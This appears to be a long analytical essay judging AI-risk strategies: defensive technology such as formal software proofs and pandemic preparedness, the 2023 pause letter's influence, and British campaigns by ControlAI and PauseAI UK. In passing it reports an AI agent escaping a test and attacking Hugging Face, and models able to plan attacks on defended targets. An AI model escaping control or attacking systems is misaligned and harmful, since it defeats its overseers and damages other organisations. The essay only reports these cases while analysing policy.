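This head start lasts only until attackers have an equally good model. In July 2026 AISI found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's filters, were about as good at hacking as the leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If all 6,202 serious flaws were real, and attackers could find them with an open-weight model four to seven months later, maintainers would have to fix roughly 30 to 50 a day to finish before then.

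Some of those flaws will be false alarms, and AISI cautions that open-weight models may not repeat Mythos Preview's jump in ability. But maintainers can't secure their software by themselves, because users still have to install each repair.

Defenders do best when they find a weakness before anyone relies on the product. Suppose a researcher uses an AI model to find a serious weakness in a proposed standard for digital signatures, which computers use to check where a message came from. If the designers withdraw the standard before anyone deploys it, defence has clearly gained, because nobody has anything to patch. The same discovery could help an attacker if the standard were already in use.

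### Software with proven properties

Proofs could let defenders avoid part of this race. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that if AI can write proofs cheaply, defenders could prove that software is free of whole classes of flaws instead of fixing them one at a time. Galois sells this kind of work, but the idea has recently become more practical.

Programmers often look for bugs by fuzzing, or running a test program that feeds a library huge numbers of odd inputs. A crash reveals a bug, but a lack of crashes doesn't rule one out. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checked proofs for 239 such test programs across 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that each compiled test program will exit normally,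 without a crash or memory error, on every input under 64 MB. Such proofs used to take experts years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), and the work also uncovered bugs that people had missed for years.

A proof of this kind rules out some attacks but not others. For example, a password checker that accepts every password could be proved never to crash and still let anyone in. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, point out that a proof covers only the property and the model of the computer that someone chose. As AI makes proofs easier to produce, choosing the property and the model becomes the hard part.

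Claude's proofs use a model of RISC-V chips, but x86 chips are much more common. Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented what the security firm Zellic believes is the first published proof of its kind for a complete Linux program on x86. Such proofs may therefore not be limited to less common chips for long.

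The number of verified libraries is not yet a good measure of progress. To calculate the share of critical software with proven properties, an evaluator would have to decide which software is critical and which properties count. Verified versions also help only if people switch to them. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* describes verifying widely used programs of under 200,000 lines, with concrete plans for adoption, as a lower-risk but still expensive bet. It also recommends exploring other defences that can protect larger programs sooner.

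In ordinary company networks, attack has probably gained on defence during 2026. Models went from failing on a hardened network to succeeding every time, while much of the defensive work doesn't protect anyone until people install it. Defence may be gaining in small, widely used libraries, because a proof protects against attackers with better models as well as today's attackers.

### Detection, vaccines and stockpiles

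In biology, an evaluator could measure how long an outbreak spreads before anyone detects it, how soon a vaccine reaches most people, and how many essential workers a mask stockpile would protect, and for how many weeks. Buterin's *d/acc* includes targets of this kind in a story about a pandemic in 2042. In the story, wastewater monitoring has caught two earlier outbreaks very early, and instructions for making a vaccine are available within weeks of scientists sequencing the new virus.

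Covid provides a baseline for vaccine speed. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and the British regulator authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine about eleven months later. Buterin reported progress on vaccines and indoor air in January 2025 but gave no figures to compare with this baseline. Vaccine speed is also hard to track from year to year, because a drill can only partly substitute for a real outbreak.

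Defence can lose ground in biology too. If each infected person would otherwise infect three others, precautions that block 70 per cent of infections reduce this to 0.9, and the outbreak shrinks. In the worst case that Buterin described to 80,000 Hours, each person would infect 18 others. The same precautions would reduce that to 5.4, so the outbreak would keep growing. Stopping it would require blocking more than 94 per cent of infections. A government could install every air filter it planned and still leave its population less safe if attackers gained access to more contagious diseases.

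Developers can also try to make attacks harder. In October 2026 AISI reported that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models was an effective safeguard, but that further training might undo it. The finding covers one safeguard on one kind of model, so it is weak evidence about whether biological defence as a whole has gained on attack.

### Why companies and governments did the work

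The proofs for 123 libraries fit Buterin's ideas well. In his 2042 story, people's AI assistants check formal proofs that privacy software works. Anyone can run a proof checker without trusting Anthropic, so the proofs also meet his condition that protective technology should not concentrate power. But this resemblance is only weak evidence that Buterin influenced the project. The evidence would be much stronger if one of Theorem's founders had come through Entrepreneur First's def/acc programme, or if internal plans at Anthropic cited Buterin as a reason for the project.

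Anthropic's reason doesn't depend on d/acc. It says AI can now easily find and exploit bugs, so the usual defences are no longer enough. Security firms also have a commercial interest. Runtime Verification, where Tolmach and Klaus work, checks the programs that move money on Ethereum, among other things. People in that business may well have read Buterin, but their customers would want to avoid losing money even if he had never written about defence.

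D/acc can't be the reason the British government set up AISI, because AISI's February 2024 progress report describes recruiting researchers since October 2023, the month before Buterin's essay. AISI has since worked with the NCSC on how defenders can use advanced AI, and its engineers have used AI models to search their own research platform for security mistakes.

Responsible scaling has a better claim than d/acc to credit for some of the defensive measures. OpenAI says it strengthened its safeguards because it could not rule out that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached the "Critical" level in its safety framework. A model can reach that level by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI gives approved security professionals a version of Astra that refuses fewer hacking requests than the public version.

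Commercial and state interest would probably have produced most of this work without d/acc, so Buterin's framework can't take much credit for it.

### What would count against d/acc

Buterin told 80,000 Hours in 2024 that it isn't a failure if attackers have the advantage in one field, because strong defences in others can make up for it. He gave the example of cannons, which made castles useless, but he thought it unclear whether physical warfare as a whole favours attack more now than a thousand years ago.

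His reply works where harms are limited and can be added up. Suppose hacking costs a country $10 billion a year and infectious disease costs $50 billion. If the cost of hacking doubles to $20 billion while better defences cut the cost of disease to $30 billion, the total falls from $60 billion to $50 billion. People can also sometimes move to a better-defended field, as when a bank shuts down its website and serves customers at its branches.

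But secure software doesn't protect anyone from an engineered disease. Buterin's reply therefore doesn't hold for fields where attackers could cause a catastrophe from which civilisation would not recover, because no improvement elsewhere would make up for it.

It also makes d/acc hard to refute unless supporters say in advance which fields matter and how much. Otherwise they can respond to setbacks in cybersecurity by pointing to progress on air filters. The preference for protective technology is a value judgement, so no test result could refute it. Buterin's claim that people can shift the balance towards defence by building the right tools is factual, though, and evidence could count against it.

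Suppose AISI ran a test with active defenders who had the newest models and as much money as the attackers. If the attackers' success rate rose from 20 to 50 to 80 per cent over three successive generations of models, it would be hard to argue that better tools favour defence in that field. Defenders might do better with a larger budget, but supporters of the claim would need to say how much larger and who would pay.

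Defence could also gain in a way that counts against d/acc. If the only effective protection required a company or government to decide who may use the best tools, people might be safer, but Buterin's claim that defence can work without concentrating power would look wrong. OpenAI's vetting of security professionals is a small step towards such control.

A third problem is time. Proofs and air filters may favour defenders in the long run, but d/acc will have failed as a strategy for AI if superintelligence arrives before enough of them are in use. Buterin's support for an emergency cut in computing power suggests that he partly accepts this.

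Defensive technology still receives little money compared with general AI, so if attackers pull further ahead in the next few years, the reason may be that Buterin persuaded too few funders rather than a flaw in the strategy. To test whether d/acc can work, an evaluator would need to compare a field where defenders got substantial extra money and staff with a similar field where they didn't.

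## The 2023 open letter for a six-month pause

Unlike defensive acceleration, pause advocacy began with a clear deadline. The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 called for an immediate six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The pause was to be "public and verifiable" and include all key developers.

No lab paused. Some company may not have been training such a model in a given month, but none announced a pause that outsiders could check. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, wrote a year later in *The Pause Letter* (2024) that the companies had if anything sped up, so even the organisers accept that the main request failed.

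Checking compliance with a pause would have been hard anyway. The Future of Life Institute suggested judging a model's power by the amount of computation used to train it. But OpenAI had published no details of how it built GPT-4, so outsiders didn't know how much computation the limit allowed.

### The claim that the letter changed the debate

Six months later, Max Tegmark, the institute's president, gave a different account of the letter's purpose. In *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, Albergotti (2023) reports that Tegmark had never expected an immediate pause. His "key goal" was to legitimise a worry that people were afraid to voice, and he was overwhelmed by the letter's success at this. He pointed to US Senate hearings and to politicians who now felt comfortable asking about AI.

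Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed the letter, told the Future of Life Institute that governments had started paying attention after it. He had earlier compared the arrival of advanced AI to aliens emailing a warning that they were coming and getting an out-of-office reply. Now, he said, governments had returned to the office and read the email. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who also signed, was less impressed. He saw "lots of photo opportunities, but not enough action", and no new laws. In March 2024 Aguirre listed President Biden's executive order on AI, the Bletchley Park summit and the EU's AI Act as developments since the letter, though he didn't directly say that the letter had caused them.

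The letter contains no request for a public debate. The closest it comes is a series of questions, such as whether to automate away all jobs, and the line that "unelected tech leaders" must not decide them. Nine days after the letter's date, the institute wrote in its FAQ that "the central hope" was for companies to pause and coordinate, and that the letter could help "channel the political will" for regulation. These statements are hard to reconcile with Tegmark's later account of his key goal.

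But many signatories did want to start a debate, and they said so long before the six months were up. In April 2023, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, wrote in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test* that he had signed "to alert the public". He thought there was little hope of persuading the companies.

Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, found the same attitude among less famous signatories. The two MIT students emailed 143 early signatories that spring, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people. Almost none had much hope of a pause when they signed. Most wanted to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public, and one, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, "disagreed with almost every line". The sample is small, and the letter was already famous by the time of the interviews, so it was easy to claim that attention had been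 the goal. But the deadline had not yet passed, so they can't have been making excuses for a failure to meet it.

It is therefore fair to treat public debate as an aim of many signatories, though it was not the organisers' stated aim. The organisers also never said how much debate would count as success, so almost any amount would have satisfied it.

### Official documents that name the letter

The best evidence that the letter had influence is *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* (2023), in which twelve Members of the European Parliament cited the letter by name in April 2023. They shared some of its concerns but disagreed with its "more alarmist statements" and did not endorse a pause. They accepted its "core message", which they took to be that powerful AI needed serious political attention. They promised rules for foundation models (large models that people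 can adapt to many uses) and asked Biden and the European Commission's president to convene a world summit.

This is close to conclusive evidence that the letter helped prompt their statement, which followed within weeks and cited it. It is much weaker evidence that the letter changed the law. The twelve, who included Parliament's two lead negotiators, Dragoş Tudorache and Brando Benifei, were already working on the AI Act. They may have cited the letter because it supported rules they already wanted. The members also gave the public's recent access to powerful AI as a reason for acting. Fox News reported that Tudorache called the demand for a pause "unnecessarily alarmist".

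The argument over whether the Act should cover general-purpose AI was also older than the letter. In the newsletter that announced the letter, the Future of Life Institute linked to a new report on technology companies' lobbying to keep such systems out of the Act, and noted that it had campaigned to include them. The letter's most plausible effect on the Act was to strengthen one side of an existing dispute.

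The institute had other examples. Jones (2023) reports in *Don't Look Up!* that the leaders of three international standards bodies cited the letter when they called for wider participation in their work. Members of a US Senate subcommittee discussed it with witnesses at a hearing on AI in defence. That shows the senators had heard of the letter, but they may well have held such a hearing without it.

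Some of the institute's evidence wasn't independent. In its FAQ, it described momentum "far beyond FLI's efforts" and cited as an example the Center for AI and Digital Policy's request that American regulators stop new GPT releases. The center's president, Marc Rotenberg, had signed the letter.

The letter's influence on the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023 is harder to judge. The summit took place seven months after the European politicians asked for one, which is consistent with the letter having had an influence. But they had asked Washington and Brussels, and the British government hosted it. British planning papers that cited the letter as a reason for the summit would be much better evidence than the dates.

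The letter may have contributed to the voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from companies, but Aguirre, one of its organisers, dismissed them as "not nearly up to the task" in Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't*.

### A jump in concern, with several possible causes

Public opinion did change in 2023. Since 2021, Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The table lists its results and the main events of that period in chronological order.

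| Date | Survey or event | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | Survey | 37% |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | |
| 12–18 December 2022 | Survey | 38% |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 | |
| 22 March 2023 | Date of the open letter | |
| 1 May 2023 | News breaks that Geoffrey Hinton has left Google | |
| 30 May 2023 | AI experts and executives sign a statement on extinction | |
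| 31 July–6 August 2023 | Survey | 52% |
| 12–18 August 2024 | Survey | 51% |
| 9–15 June 2025 | Survey | 50% |
| 22–28 June 2026 | Survey | 52% |

The 14-point rise between December 2022 and August 2023 is far too large to be a sampling error, since the latest survey's margin of error was 1.8 points. Over the same months, the share who felt equally concerned and excited fell by ten points, and the share who felt mainly excited fell by five.

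But the letter was only one event that could have caused the rise. ChatGPT had been out for less than two weeks when the December survey began, so most people first used or heard of it after that survey. Concern could have reached August's 52 per cent by rising two points a month from January to July as people got used to chatbots, or by staying at 38 per cent until the end of March and then jumping because of the letter.

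A weekly poll with the same wording would help to separate the letter's effect from that of GPT-4's release. A sharp rise in the first week of April would suggest that the letter was responsible, but GPT-4 had come out only about two weeks before the press reported the letter, so some of the rise might be a delayed response to GPT-4.

Subtracting the effects of the other events doesn't fully solve the problem either, because the letter may have contributed to some of them. Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had not signed the letter, left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. The Center for AI Safety published the extinction statement, which the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed. If the letter made it easier for any of these people to speak, it deserves part of the credit for what they achieved.

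To find out what changed people's minds, we can ask them, preferably using records from the time. Bengio's explanation supports the view that AI itself did, rather than the letter. He wrote that he probably would not have signed such a letter a year earlier, and that what changed was the unexpected acceleration of AI. He was worried before the letter, though it may have given worried experts a chance to speak together.

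The Pew question is also imprecise. It doesn't mention a pause or human extinction, and people may be concerned for other reasons. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), for instance, highlights young people's fear of losing jobs. Tegmark cited a poll in which two-thirds of Americans wanted some kind of pause, which is closer to what the signatories asked for. But he presented it as a sign of change since the letter, which one poll can't show without an earlier one for comparison.

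The Pew figure barely moved after August 2023, despite three more years of campaigning and much more powerful models, so pause advocates can't claim to have raised it since then. They may have made people who were already concerned more worried, or turned vague unease into support for a policy, but answers to the Pew question wouldn't show either change.

Evaluators could also count newspaper articles, but they would run into the same problem. Jones lists coverage in the New York Times, Time, the Economist and others, which shows that the letter got attention but not how much it added. Suppose newspapers published 100 articles on AI risk in February and 400 in April, and 150 of the April articles mentioned the letter. Even if none of those 150 would have run without the letter, it would account for only half of the increase. If some of them replaced other articles on AI risk, it would account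 for less.

### Whether the letter did harm

Critics' claims about the letter's influence also need the same kind of evidence. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, told Axios that the people who wrote the letter were "virtue signaling" and had lost credibility with AI developers. "It hurts the cause," he said. Inflection was building large models, so Hoffman had a commercial reason to dislike a pause.

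If he was right, developers should have become more reluctant to support similar appeals. Yet the heads of three leading companies signed the extinction statement about two months after the letter. Democracy Now! reported that in July 2026 more than 1,100 scientists and senior employees at AI companies asked the American government to support tools to "deliberately pace" AI development. Without the letter, more people might have signed these later appeals, but there is little sign that it did lasting damage.

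Another possible harm is polarisation, though Republicans and Democrats among the American public have moved closer together on AI. Republicans used to be more concerned, but their figure on the Pew question fell by nine points between 2023 and 2025 while Democrats' rose. By June 2025 it was 50 per cent for Republicans and 51 per cent for Democrats. The letter annoyed some critics of the AI industry, who accused the signatories of exaggerating what current models could do. An evaluator would need repeated surveys of AI researchers to find out whether the letter deepened the division between these critics and the signatories.

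Companies were already racing when the letter came out. Struckman and Kupiec quote Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announcing that "a race starts today" when the company launched its AI-powered Bing search in February 2023. The letter might have sped the race up or slowed it down slightly, but there is no good evidence for either. Some people suspect that it made the race worse, and Gizmodo joked in *Remember That Letter Calling for a Pause on AI?* (2023) that the so-called pause was "more like a firing gun". Peter Reiner, one of the signatories Struckman and Kupiec interviewed, thought the letter had given companies some cover for being cautious, but admitted that it was impossible to know.

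Some signatories had AI companies of their own, which gave opponents an easy reason to question their motives. When the letter launched, Fortune (2023) named Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture among the signatories. Elon Musk, who also signed, had registered his company xAI in Nevada about two weeks before the letter's date and announced it publicly that July. The letter didn't cause him to found xAI, and since no competitor paused, it gave him no time to catch up. To conclude that these suspicions harmed the cause, an evaluator would want evidence, such as a legislator who withheld support for a pause because of Musk.

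### From a pause to a prohibition

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports building it.

The prohibition was in one respect a bigger demand, since it might last for decades, whereas the 2023 letter called for a pause of at least six months. It also put the burden of proof on developers, which the six-month request did not. But the 2023 letter had already stated, in its most general sentence, that people should develop powerful AI only once they were confident that its effects would be good and its risks manageable. In 2025 the organisers made that principle the demand and added a requirement for public consent.

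In another respect the demand was smaller, because it applied to a kind of AI that did not yet exist. In 2023 the signatories wanted companies to stop at GPT-4. A company that had trained a far more capable model by October 2025 could have supported the new statement without changing its plans for the next year. After losing the argument for a limit at GPT-4, the organisers sensibly retreated to a higher one. They had little choice, since developers had long since passed GPT-4 and a pause at that level would have meant undoing years of work.

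The change also makes it harder to judge whether the campaign has worked. The proposed prohibition has no start date, so there is no deadline it could miss, and people may disagree about whether a given model is superintelligent.

The organisers chose their own demand, so asking for a prohibition is better evidence of their confidence than of anyone else's willingness to act. Supporters might still call it progress, and may be right, if the idea would have seemed absurd in 2023. Signatures aren't a good substitute measure, since the totals conflict even for the 2023 letter. The institute's newsletter at the launch gave more than 30,000, its copy of the letter from 5 May gave 27,565, and Struckman and Kupiec gave more than 50,000. The totals conflict partly because pranksters added false names before the institute improved its checks.

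A better sign of progress would be a government drafting a prohibition, or a company dropping a project because of one. In September 2026 the institute welcomed world leaders' calls at the United Nations for pacing and coordination, but was still asking them for "practical solutions".

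## Lobbying and protest for a pause in Britain

The 2023 letter was a single appeal, but two groups in Britain have since run longer campaigns and published figures on the results. ControlAI lobbies politicians one at a time and wants to prevent anyone from building superintelligence. PauseAI UK, the British branch of PauseAI, is best known for its protests and wants a global pause enforced by an international agency.

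### A list of 125 names

ControlAI began contacting British politicians in December 2024. It had no contacts in Parliament, and only about three of its staff did this work. They offered each politician a briefing on the risk of human extinction from AI, then asked them to sign a short statement.

ControlAI (2026) reported in March that it had briefed 279 lawmakers, and that about half of those it briefed in Britain later supported its campaign. The 279 include politicians in Canada and Germany, so the number of British supporters can't be calculated from these two figures. The British list had more than 110 names by January 2026 and 125 by 5 May. At the end of July, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) still gave the total as "more than 125", so either recruitment had slowed or ControlAI had stopped updating the number.

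In a 2026 post on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, lgonza and a colleague report that 93 of the 125 signatories sit in Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords. The other 32 sit in devolved legislatures, which have no vote on a Westminster bill. Only about 46 of the 650 MPs, or 7 per cent, had therefore signed.

ControlAI held a little over 160 meetings, and 48.5 per cent of the politicians it met who weren't already supporters signed the statement afterwards. The meetings therefore account for at most about 80 signatures. The other 45 or so signatories must have signed by email or before their meeting began, and some may already have agreed with the statement.

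The statement says that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security" and calls on Britain to deliver "on its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". It doesn't mention a pause or a ban, and a Labour MP could sign it simply to ask a Labour government to keep that promise. The list of signatories is therefore much weaker evidence of support for a pause or a ban than of support for regulation.

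### A comparison with eight other campaigns

lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI's recruitment with that of eight other British campaigns. They chose campaigns that were well known and fairly successful, and that varied in method, size and political setting. For each one they recorded how many people signed up, how long it took, how many staff worked on it, how much it asked of supporters and what advantages it started with.

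Two of the eight didn't recruit parliamentarians. The Palestine Solidarity Campaign signed up 1,152 local councillors in two months, and Greenpeace collected pledges from voters. The table shows the other six, with monthly rates calculated from the post's figures.

| Campaign | Supporters | Months | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 MPs | 42 | 9.8 |
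| ControlAI, including devolved legislatures | 125 | 16 | 7.8 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on the EU | 87 MPs | 12 | 7.3 |
| ControlAI, Westminster only | 93 MPs and peers | 16 | 5.8 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 246 MPs and peers | 66 | 3.7 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | About 50 MPs | 36 | 1.4 |
| Results UK | 375 members of parliamentary groups | 480 | 0.8 |
| Conservative Environment Network | 130 MPs at its peak | 180 | 0.7 |

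ControlAI recruited quickly, but it wasn't clearly the fastest. Counting only MPs, it gained about three a month, while the People's Pledge gained more than seven. But the People's Pledge had big advantages, since most of the public already wanted a referendum and Boris Johnson signed within ten days. The Big Ask had at least three times as many staff working on Parliament as ControlAI, and MPs could support it by adding their names to a motion with no legal force. ControlAI first had to explain an unfamiliar danger. Zero Hour is the most similar campaign. It recruited about as many MPs and peers per parliamentary staff member as ControlAI, or more, but it also had 75,000 registered supporters.

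The post goes well beyond these figures when it concludes that more funding for ControlAI's work with lawmakers is likely to be "among the most cost-effective interventions" for people worried about extinction. The authors counted signatures and staff, but did not estimate what a signature costs or how much it reduces the risk. They also rated the commitment ControlAI asks for as "high", which is generous for a statement that asks the government to keep a promise.

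The authors disclose ties to ControlAI. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found. ControlAI also supplied much of the data and commented on a draft. The authors acknowledge that it is too early to know whether the support will turn into law.

Comparing results would have been less flattering to ControlAI. Eighteen months after the Big Ask began, a climate bill was in the government's legislative programme, and it became law two years later. At the same point in ControlAI's campaign, ministers rejected its supporters' amendment.

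### An amendment that never reached a vote

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, tabled the amendment on 18 March 2026 with 11 co-sponsors from three parties. ControlAI had helped to draft it. The amendment would have added a clause to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which sets security rules for essential services. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) reproduces the text. Under the clause, ministers could have gained a last-resort power to shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency that carried a catastrophic risk. They would also have had to report to Parliament every six months on possible causes of such emergencies, including "superintelligent AI". The clause would not have slowed AI development before an emergency.

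MPs debated Sobel's clause on 16 June. Melanie Ward and Luke Myer were among those who spoke in favour, according to Hansard (2026), the official record. The minister replied that the bill already allowed the government to order a regulated organisation to stop using an AI model and isolate it. The Commons passed the bill without Sobel's clause, which was not among the three amendments put to a vote that day, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*.

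On 8 September Sobel went further and introduced a bill to prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it. The government said the bill was not the right approach. Peers had also called for an emergency "kill switch" (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). The government rejected that too, arguing that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if it remained available elsewhere (BBC report, relayed by Slashdot, 2026, in *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*).

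### Whether supporters do more than sign

Critics of ControlAI think briefings and signatures are weak evidence of success. They would be more impressed if many signatories made the danger of AI takeover one of their core issues. ControlAI also claims credit for two debates in the House of Lords, but the critics point out that peers debate several subjects every working day.

ControlAI replies that governments won't legislate, or put money and diplomatic effort into preventing superintelligence, until they understand the danger, and that almost nobody was explaining it to lawmakers before the campaign. Its supporters add that policy experts had warned them that politicians wouldn't listen to talk of extinction. The list shows that these experts were wrong about a sizeable minority of politicians.

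Some supporters, plainly including Sobel, pass the critics' test. Two weeks before the June debate, he argued for the shutdown power in another debate, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026). He has also written an article calling for action through the G20 group of large economies. John McDonnell and Desmond Swayne co-sponsored his amendment after signing ControlAI's statement, and McDonnell also signed the September letter.

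A peer speaking in the Lords on 8 January 2026 thanked ControlAI for help in preparing the speech (Parallel Parliament, 2026), which is close to proof that the group influenced what the peer said. Three weeks later, another peer asked the government to consider a moratorium and an international agreement (Westminster Brief).

Luciana Berger, the peer who leads the campaign, told Ahmed that success would mean formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat, with guardrails, and also "serious and significant investment in UK sovereign AI capabilities". She clearly treats AI as a core issue, but investing in British AI would do little to bring about a pause.

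These people are easy to find because they are active, so they are weak evidence about the typical signatory. A fairer check would draw 20 names at random from the 93 in Westminster and count how often each person raised AI risk before and after signing. It would also count mentions over the same period by 20 similar politicians who never signed. Suppose the signatories went from no mentions a year to three, and the others from none to two. Most of the increase would have come from AI becoming a bigger subject for everyone, and the signatories' extra mention might only mean that the keenest politicians had signed. Sobel's amendment left no voting record to check.

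The September letter is a better sign of commitment than the statement because its signatories asked for a ban. If all 70 also signed the statement, about three-quarters of ControlAI's supporters in Westminster have moved from asking for regulation to asking for a ban. Comparing the two lists of signatories would show how many signed both.

### The government's own clause

In March, ControlAI wrote that 2026 would be the year to turn its momentum in Britain into "concrete policy change", so the argument that recognition comes first should not excuse a lack of results for much longer.

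For most of the year ministers conceded little. On 20 May an MP asked what they would do to move beyond voluntary commitments, given warnings of existential risk. The minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, cited existing rules on how people use AI and new powers over chatbots (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions Debate*, 2026). In the Lords on 4 June, the government responded by citing a bill that would help businesses test new products (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

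The government's position changed in the autumn. On 12 October, Narayan told Parliament that the government was considering how to strengthen the cyber bill against AI cyberattacks and loss of control (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). A week later, the government tabled an amendment meant to help it understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes a new government clause that would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

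This is the best candidate for an effect of campaigning on British policy. The government was changing the same bill that Sobel had tried to amend, and was now talking about loss of control. But Narayan did not credit any campaign, and other causes are plausible. Britain had a new prime minister, who had given the AI minister a seat in cabinet meetings. In July OpenAI had revealed that an AI agent had escaped from a test and attacked another company, Hugging Face. That incident might have led ministers to act even without ControlAI's briefings.

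The October amendment also looks more like a proposal from PauseAI UK than like Sobel's shutdown power. PauseAI UK wanted officials to tell the AI Security Institute about cyberattacks that use AI in new ways, and by its account the MP Iqbal Mohamed tabled an amendment for it. A similar proposal was before MPs on 16 June. The resemblance is weak evidence of PauseAI UK's influence, since anyone worried about AI attacks might want better reporting of them.

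### Counting the marchers

PauseAI UK spends about £100,000 a year on staff and activities. As of early 2025, its largest protest had drawn fewer than 50 people. In February 2026 it marched past technology companies' offices in King's Cross, London, with Pull the Plug, a group that campaigns against the harms AI already causes. PauseAI UK estimated the turnout at about 300, and Pull the Plug estimated 500.

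PauseAI UK says its protests have doubled in size about every seven months, though it describes the trend as very rough. The rate depends on who is counted. Attendance grew from 50 to 300 in a year, which means doubling every 4.6 months. But PauseAI UK says that it and another group each brought half of the 300, and growing from 50 to 150 means doubling about every 7.6 months. Its director thinks 150 is a little low because many people came to support both groups.

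It is also unclear what caused the growth. PauseAI UK expects AI progress to bring in most of its new members. But a protest in February 2025 was unusually small, which the director said was because he had been busy and put less work into it. He added that attendance always depends strongly on how much work goes into organising. If so, the larger crowds may mainly reflect more staff time, and attendance could stop growing if the budget stops growing.

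In one of PauseAI UK's hopeful scenarios, a million people march in Westminster and the prime minister agrees to negotiate a pause. If attendance at its protests kept doubling every seven months from 300, it would take almost seven years to reach a million. The group doesn't expect to reach that number through this growth alone. It thinks a serious AI accident would bring people out to protest, and wants to have an organisation ready for that.

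The group also lobbies politicians, with mixed results. It proposed the debate on AI safety that MPs held in December 2025, and believes that three of them used its notes in their speeches. It said that a film screening in Parliament helped to inform MPs and peers about AI legislation, but when asked about attendance, the director said that two MPs and one peer had come.

Its most interesting result concerns Google DeepMind. In August 2025 more than 60 British politicians signed its open letter criticising the company for not giving the AI Security Institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. A few months later, Google gave the institute early access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro. This change in conduct is consistent with the letter having had an effect, but the institute was presumably pressing for access itself, and Google may have planned to provide it anyway.

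### What a lost campaign is worth

With a budget of £100,000, PauseAI UK might be good value even if it had only a small chance of changing Google's mind. Campaigners can use the same reasoning to defend a campaign that failed.

In November 2020 the British government announced that it would cut foreign aid from 0.7 to 0.5 per cent of national income. A group of volunteers, many from the effective altruism movement, helped voters email their MPs, hoping that enough Conservatives would rebel to reverse the cut. The government won the deciding vote in July 2021.

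The campaigners reviewed their own work and concluded that it had probably been worthwhile. They argued that the government had found it harder to win than anyone expected. It had avoided a vote in March, and they had heard that the prime minister and chancellor each spent several days winning MPs over. A future government that remembered this might restore the money sooner. The campaigners gave themselves 3 per cent of the credit for the extra difficulty. From this they estimated that a donation to the campaign did about 20 times as much good as one to a highly recommended charity, or three times as much after allowing for weak evidence. They warned that someone else could reasonably get an answer ten times higher or lower.

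This reasoning can be correct. If a losing campaign costs £50,000 and raises by one percentage point the chance that a later government restores £1 billion of aid, its expected value is £10 million of aid, or 200 times its cost. But nobody can observe a change of one percentage point, so the supporters of almost any lost campaign can assume one.

The rebellion provides little evidence of whether the campaign worked. Three of the 47 Conservative MPs the group targeted rebelled (6.4 per cent), as did 21 of the 316 it didn't target (6.6 per cent). The campaigners had deliberately left out MPs who were certain to rebel, so the emails may have raised the rate among those targeted, but the figures are also consistent with the campaign having had no effect. The campaigners acknowledged that they had judged their work by a different chain of effects from the one they had planned.

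In February 2025 the government announced a further cut in aid, to 0.3 per cent by 2027, which counts against their hopes of a lasting deterrent. Labour had replaced the Conservatives by then, so ministers had less reason to remember a Conservative rebellion, but a lasting deterrent would have had to survive a change of government.

Supporters of Sobel's amendment could similarly argue that he lost in June but made ministers think about loss of control, which led to the October clause. To keep this argument from becoming an excuse, campaigners could write down before a vote what would count as a useful defeat, such as 60 MPs voting in favour or a minister promising a review. They would then have to count the campaign as a failure if only 15 MPs voted in favour and the minister promised nothing.

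### When protesters did get a moratorium

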